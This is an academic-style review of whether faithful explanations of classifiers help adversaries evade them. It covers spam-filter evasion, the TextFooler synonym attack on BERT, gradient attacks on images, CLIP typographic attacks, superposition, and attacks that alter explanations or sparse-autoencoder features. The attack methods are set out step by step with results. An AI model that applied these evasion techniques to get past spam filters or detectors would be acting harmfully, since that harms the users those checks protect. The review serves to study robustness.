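The basic filter is a simplified version of a Bayesian spam filter, which learns how much more often each word appears in a user's spam than in their ordinary mail, and combines these ratios as though words occurred independently. Taking logarithms turns the combination into a sum of word weights. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) pointed out that spammers can get past such a filter only by using fewer incriminating words, as with the misspelling above, or more innocent ones. He reported that neither method was working yet, and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

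Spammers were trying to hide the words that gave them away. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports that John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, told a conference at MIT about spellings such as "V1agra". Most recipients could read them, but basic word-blocking software might not recognise them.

In early 2004, Graham-Cumming demonstrated an attack that used innocent words instead. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC account of it. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best collection of words to add. The attack searches for words with large negative weights, using only the knowledge of which messages arrive. A spammer would rarely get that feedback from a stranger's inbox, so the attack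 showed that the filter was weak more than it provided a practical way to evade it.

In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) also tested an easier source of words, the uncommon ones that appeared near his email address on the web. His filter treated around 40% of them as purely innocent, but they worked less well than the 10,000 messages. He attributed the filter's weakness to its naivety, because it counts an innocent word as innocent wherever it appears in the message.

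The sales pitch stayed in the message throughout. A faithful explanation of the original spam would have named the sales words, and it would still have been accurate about that message after the attack succeeded.

### An attack built on the deletion test

An attacker can't look up word weights in a neural network, but can estimate which words matter by deleting them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in an attack called TextFooler. The attacker only needs to submit texts and read the predicted probabilities, without access to the classifier's internals.

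TextFooler begins by deleting each word of the text in turn. If the predicted class stays the same, a word's importance score is

p(x) − p(x∖w)

where w is the word. This is exactly the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names only that word. If the deletion changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's probability. With two classes this doubles the score, because whatever one class loses the other gains.

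The attack then works down the list from the most important word, skipping common words such as "the". For each word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that, by an automatic measure, change the sentence's meaning too much. If one of the remaining synonyms changes the decision, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word. In one negative film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's decision but left the meaning almost the same.

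Jin and colleagues also ran the attack with words picked at random instead of by rank, changing the same share of words and choosing synonyms the same way. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT-based classifiers.

| Texts | Words changed | No attack | Ranked words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 16.7 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| News topics | 22.0 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
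| Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | 18.5 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

Replacing random words in the film reviews lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 18 points, while replacing the words that the deletion test ranks highest lowers it by about 75. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from knowing which words the classifier relies on. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a faithful explanation can show how to evade a classifier, because the comparison with random words isolates the contribution of the ranking.

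The ranking's usefulness to the attack is also some evidence that it was faithful in a broader sense than the deletion test alone could establish. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them but attacks by replacing them with synonyms. If the ranking described only the effects of deletion, it should not have helped the attack nearly so much.

Some of the altered texts were not genuine evasions. Jin and colleagues had people label a mixture of original and altered texts, and the two versions got the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. In the remaining cases, the true class may have changed along with the classifier's answer. The judges checked 100 altered texts from each collection, and the altered film reviews came from an attack on an older type of network, not on BERT.

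Withholding explanations from the public would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker computes the ranking by querying the classifier. TextFooler needed 166 queries on average for a film-review sentence of about 20 words. The ranking takes one query per word, so it accounts for only roughly an eighth of the total, and the search for synonyms takes up most of the rest.

The weaknesses were largely specific to each classifier. Jin and colleagues gave BERT long film reviews that had been altered to fool an older word-based network, and BERT still classified 90.2% of them correctly. An accurate account of what one classifier relies on can therefore be a poor guide to evading another, even when both do the same task on the same texts.

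In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a spam filter for text messages. The filter was based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and was 98.75% accurate on unaltered test messages. In a small set of spam messages, they swapped some letters for digits, inserted extra spaces and added a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the messages changed from spam to legitimate, and in most of the examples shown the probability moved only slightly.

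These changes closely resemble the two that evade the basic filter, so the result suggests that a modern classifier can be harder to fool with crude tricks. It doesn't show that the filter is robust, and Hummel and colleagues don't claim that it does, because they fixed the changes in advance and did not search for ones that worked. In the TextFooler experiment, random words did far less damage than chosen ones, so a filter that withstands preset changes could still fail against an adversary who looks for its weak points.

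### Reading an evasion off a gradient

For images, an explainer and an attack can both compute the gradient. One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is −(1/p) times the gradient of p, so the two gradients always have opposite signs. When the classifier is right, the attack therefore moves each pixel against the sign the explainer reports for it. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), does the same in many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

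Hummel and colleagues ran both attacks on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It was 98.63% accurate on unaltered images. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.15, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 60.20% and PGD reduced it to 32.47%. The network recognised one unaltered image of a 7 with 99.9% confidence, but classified the altered version as a 1 with 71% confidence.

By definition, a gradient correctly describes how a classifier's output responds to very small changes in the pixels. In the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, however, gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. An explanation can therefore be nearly useless for showing what happens when pixels are removed and still be an excellent guide for an adversary who changes them slightly.

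### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers rely on patterns these attacks can disrupt with tiny changes because the patterns really do predict the class. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

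Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a pattern as a function g that gives each picture x a number. The pattern is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed alteration δ for each picture:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

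Patterns that meet the first condition but not the second are useful but fragile.

A made-up example shows how a pattern can predict the class reliably and still be easy to reverse. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each number averages 0.01 above some midpoint in pictures of one class and 0.01 below it in pictures of the other, with independent random variation of about 0.1. Any one number is a poor guide to the class, because the variation is ten times larger than the signal. But the sum of all the deviations from the midpoint averages +30.7 for one class and −30.7 for the other, with a spread of only about 5.5, so its sign would almost never indicate the wrong class. An adversary can move the sum from one side to the other by shifting every number by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file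 and too small a change for people to notice.

A faithful heat map of a classifier that used this sum would show faint speckle across the whole picture, which would mean nothing to most people.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real classifiers use such patterns. They picked a new class for each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each picture very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network assigned it to the new class, and changed its label to match. The resulting collection looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that is plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

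The new network learned something useful from the alterations, which it should not have done if they were meaningless quirks of the original network. It was 63.3% accurate when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

The alterations may have added some visible features of the new class to the pictures. A follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment is less open to this doubt. It assigned the new class from the old one by a fixed rule, so that every dog became, say, a cat. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dog shapes "cat" and so fail on real photographs of dogs. The network still reached 43.7%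 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contained mainly the patterns used by a network already resistant to small alterations. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and considerably harder to evade than usual. The patterns in the data therefore have a large effect on how hard a network is to evade, even when the training method doesn't change.

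Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as classifiers rely on fragile patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. Methods that force explanations to look tidy may hide what the classifier uses. This is a clear case for the separation view from trained networks, because the faithful explanation names the same fragile pattern that makes the classifier easy to evade.

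Later work has qualified both parts of the account given by Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern that looks like noise may be part of something recognisable, such as an animal's outline. If so, a faithful explanation could be more meaningful to people than Ilyas and colleagues feared, but the classifier would be no harder to evade, because a recognisable pattern can still be fragile.

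*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. It calls these adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and mentioned another researcher's set of adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Bugs separate faithfulness from robustness more sharply than predictive patterns do. An explanation of ordinary decisions might include a predictive pattern that an evasion uses, but a blind spot may play no part in those decisions, in which case a true explanation of them would leave it out.

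### A written label on an apple

Adversaries can also exploit something entirely visible. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an example in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Some units in CLIP respond to a subject in any form. One responds to pictures of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The explanation "this unit responds to the subject, whether someone shows it or writes it" is short and easy to understand.

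It also suggests a way to evade the network, which is to write the name of the wrong class on the object. The researchers called this a typographic attack. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod with a probability of over 99%, though any person can see that the object is still an apple.

A classifier can be easy to evade even when its explanation is clear, rather than fragile speckle that looks like nonsense. The explanation of CLIP was very clear, yet a pen and a piece of paper were enough to evade the model.

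### Would a good explanation have given a warning?

Someone who values explanations could reply that faithfulness helps people achieve evasion robustness, even if the two are different properties. The explanation of the basic filter listed "winner" and "prize", so whoever ran the filter could have asked how a spammer might disguise those words and added spelling correction.

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, reviews more than 300 papers and classifies 75 of them by who uses the explanations and what for. Model designers use them to find and remove faulty features, such as accidental patterns in the training data. The other two groups are the people who operate the finished model and adversaries, who can use an explanation to find a weakness and improve an attack. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security papers that provide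 explanations for users and designers but also expose those explanations to adversaries.

A faithful explanation can therefore help defenders improve the filter or help adversaries evade it, but it does not strengthen the filter by itself.

The reply has a more serious weakness, because the explanation covers only half of the problem. Suppose the owner of the basic filter reads the explanation "winner, prize" and adds only spelling correction. Misspelling the words no longer works, since "w1nner pr1ze free" now scores 4. But adding "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" still lowers the score to −1. The explanation could not show this because those words were not in the message. Their absence was part of the reason the message was flagged, since it contained no words that the filter counts as innocent.

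Scoring every word in the message wouldn't help either. As with the earlier toy filter, even an exact attribution has no score for a word the message doesn't contain.

Defenders of explanations can answer that the owner should have asked for a different kind. Some explanations also list relevant features that are missing from the message. For a filter this simple, the full table of weights explains every decision and reveals both evasions. This objection is correct, and it limits what the separation view can claim, because how much warning an explanation gives depends on what it covers. But the full table would also show a spammer both evasions, and reading it would not make the filter any harder to evade.

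Such tables are also hard to use in practice. Bayesian filters learn from each person's own mail, so the innocent words differ from person to person. A contributor to the *spam classification breaker* thread guessed that Graham-Cumming's filter favoured words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriot" because he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. No filter designer would think to check those words, and an explanation of one intercepted spam message would never include them.

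### Many absent features at once

Neural networks may have a version of this problem on a much larger scale. Each layer represents its input as a list of numbers, and many researchers think each feature the layer detects, such as fur or wheels, corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This is called superposition.

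Write a_i for how strongly feature i is active and v_i for its direction, with length 1. When later layers look for feature j, the reading they get is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all the other features i

The product v_i · v_j measures the overlap between the two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. The sum stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

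Suppose a hundred features each overlap by 0.05 with "dog". If three of them are fully active in a photograph of a bus, they add only 0.15 to the reading for "dog". An adversary who alters the photograph so that all hundred are active at strength 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real dog would. A faithful explanation of the original photograph would name the features that were active in it, but the attack works mainly through features that were inactive.

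*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when superposition formed. The paper left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any alteration. Each input contains evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer numbers than classes, which forces the directions representing the classes to overlap. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, the network kept the directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any alteration that changed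 the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

The attacks succeeded when the directions overlapped, and they followed the pattern the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most effective alteration from the network's weights and compared it with the alterations PGD found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was 0.97 with six classes compressed into two numbers and 0.92 with ninety classes compressed into thirty.

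Image classifiers showed signs of the same effect. An alteration that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", though the picture contained neither. The correlation between these side effects and those predicted from the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 when the network had to represent ten classes with two numbers, but only 0.16 with ten numbers. The networks with the strongest effect were rather artificial, since compressing the classes this much reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 58.7%.

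Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied ResNet18, a standard image network, without adding a bottleneck. They counted active features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a layer's activations down into separate features. In the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 features were active for clean images and 351 for images altered by the PGD attack. On average, therefore, at least 225 of the features active in an attacked image had been inactive in the original. The weaker FGSM attack raised the average only to 128.

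The count depends on the autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary images and may inaccurately represent the activations that an attack produces. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they cannot change the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect on its robustness. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is enough to cause them, and that other causes are possible.

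Their analysis also includes the case that best supports the objection about warnings. In their simplest network, the most effective alteration for turning one class into another depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. A gradient would reveal this alteration in full, because it gives a value to every input feature, including those that are currently zero. In the spam filter, the gradient for "agenda" is −2 whether or not the word is in the message. A gradient explanation therefore covers absent features, at least when the model is a plain weighted sum. In an image classifier with many layers, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so it describes the classifier's behaviour only for pictures very close to the one it was computed for. The attacks in these experiments therefore recalculated the gradient at each of 50 steps, and an explanation of the original picture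 contains only the gradient for the first step.

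## The view that an unstable explanation is an unfaithful one

An explanation can change even when the decision doesn't, as with the dog photograph whose heat map changed after an invisible alteration. Many researchers conclude that the explainer has failed, because the classifier presumably reached its decision in the same way both times. If they are right, stability is part of faithfulness, and an attack that changes only the explanation shows that the explainer gave a false one.

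### The argument from similar inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg found this idea behind many of the papers they surveyed, and stated it as the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.

Suppose x and x′ are similar inputs that receive the same decision. By the assumption, the classifier reasoned similarly about both. Faithful explanations reflect that reasoning, so they should be similar too. If an explainer's two explanations are very different, at least one must be unfaithful, although we can't tell which from this argument.

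Jacovi and Goldberg left the merits of the assumption for later discussion rather than defending it. They pointed out that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one bad pair of inputs is enough to disprove it, while a proof would require checking very many pairs, or even every possible input. They also considered it unproductive to keep collecting such disproofs.

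The words "if and only if" combine two claims. The first is that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, and the second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. The argument about stability depends on the second claim.

The argument also assumes that similar reasoning has only one faithful description, which can be false even for a single input. The filter mentioned earlier flags any message containing "free" or "gratis". If a message contains both words, either is enough for the decision, so an explainer can name either one. An explainer that switches between them is unstable, even though each answer is incomplete rather than false.

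### The first attacks on explanations of images

Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pairs of images that would expose unstable explanations. They tested three explainers on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one; and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations on the picture with its activations on a reference picture. For each explainer, they found alterations that people could not see and that left the predicted class unchanged but produced a very different explanation map. Influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training examples that affected it, were also vulnerable.

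*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the intuition behind these attacks. Photographs often lie close to a boundary between classes, so a slight alteration can push one across and change the decision. An attack on the explanation instead moves the photograph along the boundary, which leaves the decision unchanged.

Ghorbani and Abid linked the instability to the Hessian H, the table of a function's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from one point to the next. For a small alteration δ,

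f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

If δ is at right angles to the gradient, ∇f(x) · δ is zero and the output hardly changes. But the gradient changes by Hδ, which can be large where the function curves sharply. In a picture with thousands of pixels, an attacker can choose from thousands of independent directions at right angles to the gradient.

Suppose a network's score depends on two pixel values, a and b, through the formula a + 50b². At a = 1 and b = 0, the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient explanation gives a all the credit. Raising b to 0.02 increases the score only to 1.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), which gives b twice as much credit as a. Both gradients are right, because the slope of the score changed between the two inputs.

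In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned the demand for stability into something researchers could measure. Their approach compares the size of the change in the explanation with the size of the change in the input:

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Here E(x) is the explanation of x, and the experimenter looks for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest ratio. In the example above, the explanation changes by 2 when the input changes by 0.02, so the ratio is 100. The ratio measures stability, and it measures faithfulness only if the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified is true.

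Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that better isolates the explainer. According to *eXIAA*, they added a constant shift to the input image, which the network's bias (a fixed number that each unit adds to its sum) cancelled out. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 0.6 to a unit's sum. Adding 0.5 to the pixel raises its contribution to 2.1, and lowering the bias by 1.5 restores the original sum. Everything the network does after that is identical, but an explainer that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient now gives this pixel a score of 2.1 instead of 0.6.

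A change in the network's later computation can't account for this difference. Both scores accurately give the effect of setting the pixel to zero, but zero stands for a different shade after the shift. An explanation would be misleading only if it reported how much the pixel "mattered" without specifying which shade replaces it.

### Attacks on explanations of text

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) extended these attacks to text in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. Their method closely resembles TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, but it attacks the explanation rather than the decision. It blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the explanation. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms for each word and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the decision. It stops after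 replacing a set share of the words, at most 40% in these experiments.

They tested gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights on five text datasets and six kinds of network. They mainly measured the correlation between the word scores before and after the attack, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The attack lowered this correlation much more than random synonym substitutions did. No kind of network had clearly more stable gradient-based explanations than the others, but the attention weights of BERT and similar networks seemed steadier than those of the older network tested.

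In one example, a classifier labelled a report about an air base in Romania as world news with 99% confidence. After the attack its confidence was still 97%, but the correlation between the word scores before and after was −0.07. In another, the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" in a sentence about a horror film, which lowered the correlation to 0.18.

Ivankay and colleagues concluded that the explanations lacked faithfulness, citing the assumption from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper. But these inputs were probably not all similar in the sense the assumption requires. The altered news report had "Clinton" in place of "Rumsfeld", which changes what the story is about, even if it is still world news. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled a list of common replacements that an attacker could apply without querying the classifier, including "tar" for "oil" and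 "Goldman" for "Reuters". A classifier might well have learned that the name of a news agency and the name of a bank indicate different kinds of story. If so, a faithful explanation should change when one replaces the other.

### Later attacks on images and internal features

*eXIAA*, the 2025 attack on image explanations, needs much less access to the classifier than most earlier image attacks. The attacker sees only the classifier's predictions and explanations, and alters the image only once. If the classifier's top prediction for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "cat", the attacker finds another picture that it classifies as a cat with high confidence. The explainer identifies the pixel values in the cat picture that most support "cat", and the attacker blends them faintly into the dog photograph.

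The experimenters compared this with adding random noise. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference pictures. The blended values had a weight of 6%. In each cell, the first number is the total change in the pixel scores as a percentage of the original scores' total size, so it can exceed 100%. The second is the average change in the classifier's confidence in the original class, in percentage points.

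| Network and share of supporting pixel values used | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1% | 17.8 / 0.75 | 21.8 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, 20% | 66.9 / 3.18 | 58.1 / 1.30 |
| Vision transformer, 1% | 45.4 / 0.76 | 21.6 / 0.12 |
| Vision transformer, 20% | 129.3 / 3.27 | 68.7 / 0.68 |

On ResNet-18, noise changed the explanation about as much as the attack did, and more than the attack when the attacker used only 1% of the values. Most of the instability there therefore doesn't depend on a clever adversary. On the vision transformer, the attack was around twice as effective as noise, but the attacker had added exactly the pixels that the explainer associated with "cat". If the classifier responded to those pixels, a faithful explanation of the altered photograph should differ from the explanation of the original. The small change in confidence doesn't rule out such a response.

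Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied explanations of what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations, and researchers give many of these features plain-word labels. Li and colleagues replaced or added one token (a word or part of a word) in a short text, searching for the change that would most alter the set of active features. They then measured how many of the most active features the original and altered texts shared.

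In their main results, this overlap fell to roughly 20–30%, and other models and collections of texts showed similar trends. When another language model replaced one word with an ordinary synonym, the overlap was still 66–73%. None of these synonyms switched off the features that Li and colleagues had selected as the most active in the original text, so someone reading only the few strongest features might have noticed little difference.

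Li and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had changed how the language model itself represented the text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect business headlines and positive sentences from film reviews. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. Depending on the model, they missed the business topic up to 1.8 percentage points more often in the altered headlines, and the positive sentiment 1.5 to 4.5 points more often in the altered reviews. Li and colleagues concluded that the attacks had changed the autoencoder's features without substantially changing the model's own representation.

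This is better evidence than an unchanged decision alone because it comes from inside the model, but it is not conclusive. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the activations by a fixed formula, so if the features changed, the activations must have changed too, though not in a way that affected the probe much. The probe only measures whether a headline concerns business, and a model can represent many other things about the headline.

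The headlines were also very short, typically 5 to 10 tokens, so replacing one token changed a tenth to a fifth of the input. Li and colleagues measured similarity by counting changed tokens, which makes replacing "good" with "bad" as small a change as replacing it with "fine".

### What an unchanged decision leaves open

Ju and colleagues call the inference from instability to unfaithfulness a logic trap. They object that getting the same decision on two inputs is very weak evidence that the classifier reasoned about them in the same way. A classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few classes. If there are two classes, even a classifier that reasoned completely at random would give both inputs the same answer half the time.

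Evasion gives another reason to doubt this view. When an invisible change to a picture alters a classifier's decision, everyone accepts that the network processed two nearly identical pictures differently. Ju and colleagues argue that such a change could just as easily alter the processing without altering the class. Attackers who search for a picture that gets the same decision but a different explanation may be finding these cases.

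To test this, Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose reasons they could observe without an explainer. The first part selects a few words from the text, and the second makes the decision from those words alone, so when the selected words change, the information behind the decision has changed too. On film-review sentences, the first part selected 20% of the words and the classifier was 85.6% accurate.

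They then used TextFooler's synonym replacements to search for texts that received the same decision but led the classifier to select different words. They compared the two selections with an F1 score, which is 1 when the selections match and 0 when they have nothing in common. Synonyms counted as the same word, so replacing a selected word did not by itself lower the score.

With 10% of the words replaced, the average similarity was 0.32, and for 31.8% of the sentences the classifier selected entirely different words in at least one altered version. With 20% replaced, the similarity fell to 0.18 and that share rose to 50.5%. On a harder task, in which the classifier judges how two sentences are related, the similarity was between 0.37 and 0.52. On this task the classifier selected 40% of the words and was about 66% accurate.

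The experiment shows that a network can make the same decision about two similar texts on the basis of different words, but not how often ordinary classifiers do so. BERT uses the whole text, whereas this classifier had to choose about four words from a sentence of 20, and a small disturbance could replace one adequate choice with another. The search was also for the worst case, so the figures don't represent the typical effect of synonyms on a classifier. The experiment doesn't prove that the reasons changed in the earlier attacks on images and text, only that an unchanged decision doesn't rule out a change in the reasons.

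The basic spam filter is a simpler case because its reasons are fully visible. It gives "winner" a weight of 3, "prize" 2 and "free" 1, adds these up and subtracts 2. Suppose it also gives "award" a weight of 0.5. Replacing "prize" with "award" in "winner prize free" lowers the score from 4 to 2.5 and the spam probability from 0.982 to 0.924, so the filter still flags the message. But the two most influential words change from "winner" and "prize" to "winner" and "free".

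| Message | Words named | Comprehensiveness | Ablation sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner prize free | winner, prize | 0.713 | 0.029 |
| winner award free | winner, free | 0.742 | 0.043 |
| winner award free | winner, award | 0.655 | 0.107 |

The first two lists are both true. The last row shows the explanation if the explainer kept its output as stable as possible by replacing "prize" with "award". This explanation would do worse on both measures, because "award" contributes less than "free". Forcing an explainer to be stable can therefore make it less faithful.

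The choice of measure also affects how unstable the explanation seems. The word scores change from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 0.5, 1), and the correlation between them is still 0.76. Comparing only the two highest-scoring words makes the difference look larger, since half of that list changes. If "award" had a weight of 0.99, it would be almost as important as "free", but the list would change in the same way.

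The assumption fails for this filter if "reasoning" means whatever produced the output for a particular message, because that changed. An explanation of a single decision is usually about reasoning in this sense. Someone could defend the assumption by using "reasoning" to mean applying the weights, which were the same both times. That is also a reasonable use of the word, but the table of weights describes reasoning in that sense, and a list of the two most influential words in one message doesn't.

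The dispute over each attack is therefore whether it changed the model's reasoning or only the explainer's description of it. A changed explanation could result from either, but ablating the original and altered inputs separately can help to tell them apart. Some researchers instead alter the classifier so that explainers produce wrong descriptions of it. Those explanations are unfaithful, so they don't show that an adversary can manipulate faithful ones.

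Ju and colleagues think researchers should keep testing stability. They recommend testing explainers on classifiers that are harder to evade, since these are more likely to process similar inputs in similar ways. They also recommend leaving out low-confidence decisions. Neither measure guarantees that the classifier's reasons stayed the same. In the air base example, the classifier's confidence was 97% or higher both times, so leaving out low-confidence decisions would not have excluded it.

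### Whether the explanation should change with the decision

Manna and Sett (2024) demand the opposite in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They agree with Ju and colleagues that an explanation may change because the model's reasoning has changed, so they look at cases where a slight alteration changes the classifier's decision. They argue that the classifier's reasoning must have changed in these cases, and that a faithful explanation should show this. They call the size of the change in the explanation its adversarial sensitivity.

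This argument relies on the other half of the assumption, that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions. Manna and Sett present the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explainer that passes may still be unfaithful, since random scores would also change.

They altered texts in three ways: replacing words with synonyms, changing characters within words, and changing details such as names, places and numbers. They measured the distance between the rankings of words before and after as

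d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation. Identical rankings give a distance of 0, unrelated rankings give 0.5 and reversed rankings give 1. The table shows their results for BERT on film-review sentences. SHAP, like LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text. "× input" means that the explainer multiplies its result by the numbers that represent each word.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Synonyms | Characters | Names and numbers |
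|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

LIME and SHAP did well on both kinds of test, but the other explainers ranked differently on the two. The plain gradient had higher comprehensiveness than gradient × input, yet was by far the least sensitive explainer. The last column is based on less evidence than the others, because changing names and numbers rarely fooled the classifier. Manna and Sett take the results as a reason to use adversarial sensitivity alongside ablation, or instead of it.

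Some of the high sensitivity scores may arise because these explainers score each word by how much it supports the predicted class. When a two-class decision changes, a word that supported the old class counts against the new one, so its score can change sign even if the classifier treats the word exactly as before. This would reverse the ranking and give a distance close to 1. Researchers often report plain gradients as absolute values, as both Ivankay and colleagues and *eXIAA* do, and absolute values can't change sign. Consistent with this explanation, many of the distances are well above 0.5, which means that the rankings were partly reversed. Every explainer except the plain gradient was also less sensitive on a four-class collection of news stories, where the scores for one class are not simply the opposite of those for another.

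Calling the test necessary is also a problem. Suppose the basic filter receives the message "prize award", which scores 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, just over the threshold. Misspelling "award" lowers the score to 0, so the filter no longer flags the message. The filter's calculation is almost the same, and a faithful explanation of its spam score would still put "prize" first. Manna and Sett exclude many borderline cases like this by keeping only altered texts that the classifier assigns to the new class with at least 70% probability. Even then, the total score can change a lot without changing the ranking of the words.

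### Explanations that hold for a neighbourhood

People who value stability can argue that users need explanations that hold for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, without claiming that every unstable explanation is false. The owner of a spam filter usually reads the explanation for one message to learn how the filter will treat similar messages. An explanation that lists "winner" and "prize" can be true of that message and still be a poor guide to how the filter will treat a version that says "award".

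The two kinds of explanation differ for the earlier network, whose score for "dog" is the larger of two pixel values. If those values are 1.00 and 0.99, swapping them moves all of the gradient's credit from one pixel to the other. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture gives each pixel about half of the credit, provided the noise is much larger than 0.01, and swapping the values hardly changes this. The plain gradient describes the network's behaviour at the exact picture and the average describes it over nearby pictures, so neither should be presented as the other.

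This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to assess how faithful explanations are over particular neighbourhoods of inputs. It also makes the demand for stability more precise, because an explanation meant to cover a neighbourhood has to be checked on other inputs in it. If the explanation changes on those inputs, it was applied too broadly, even if it was correct for the original input.

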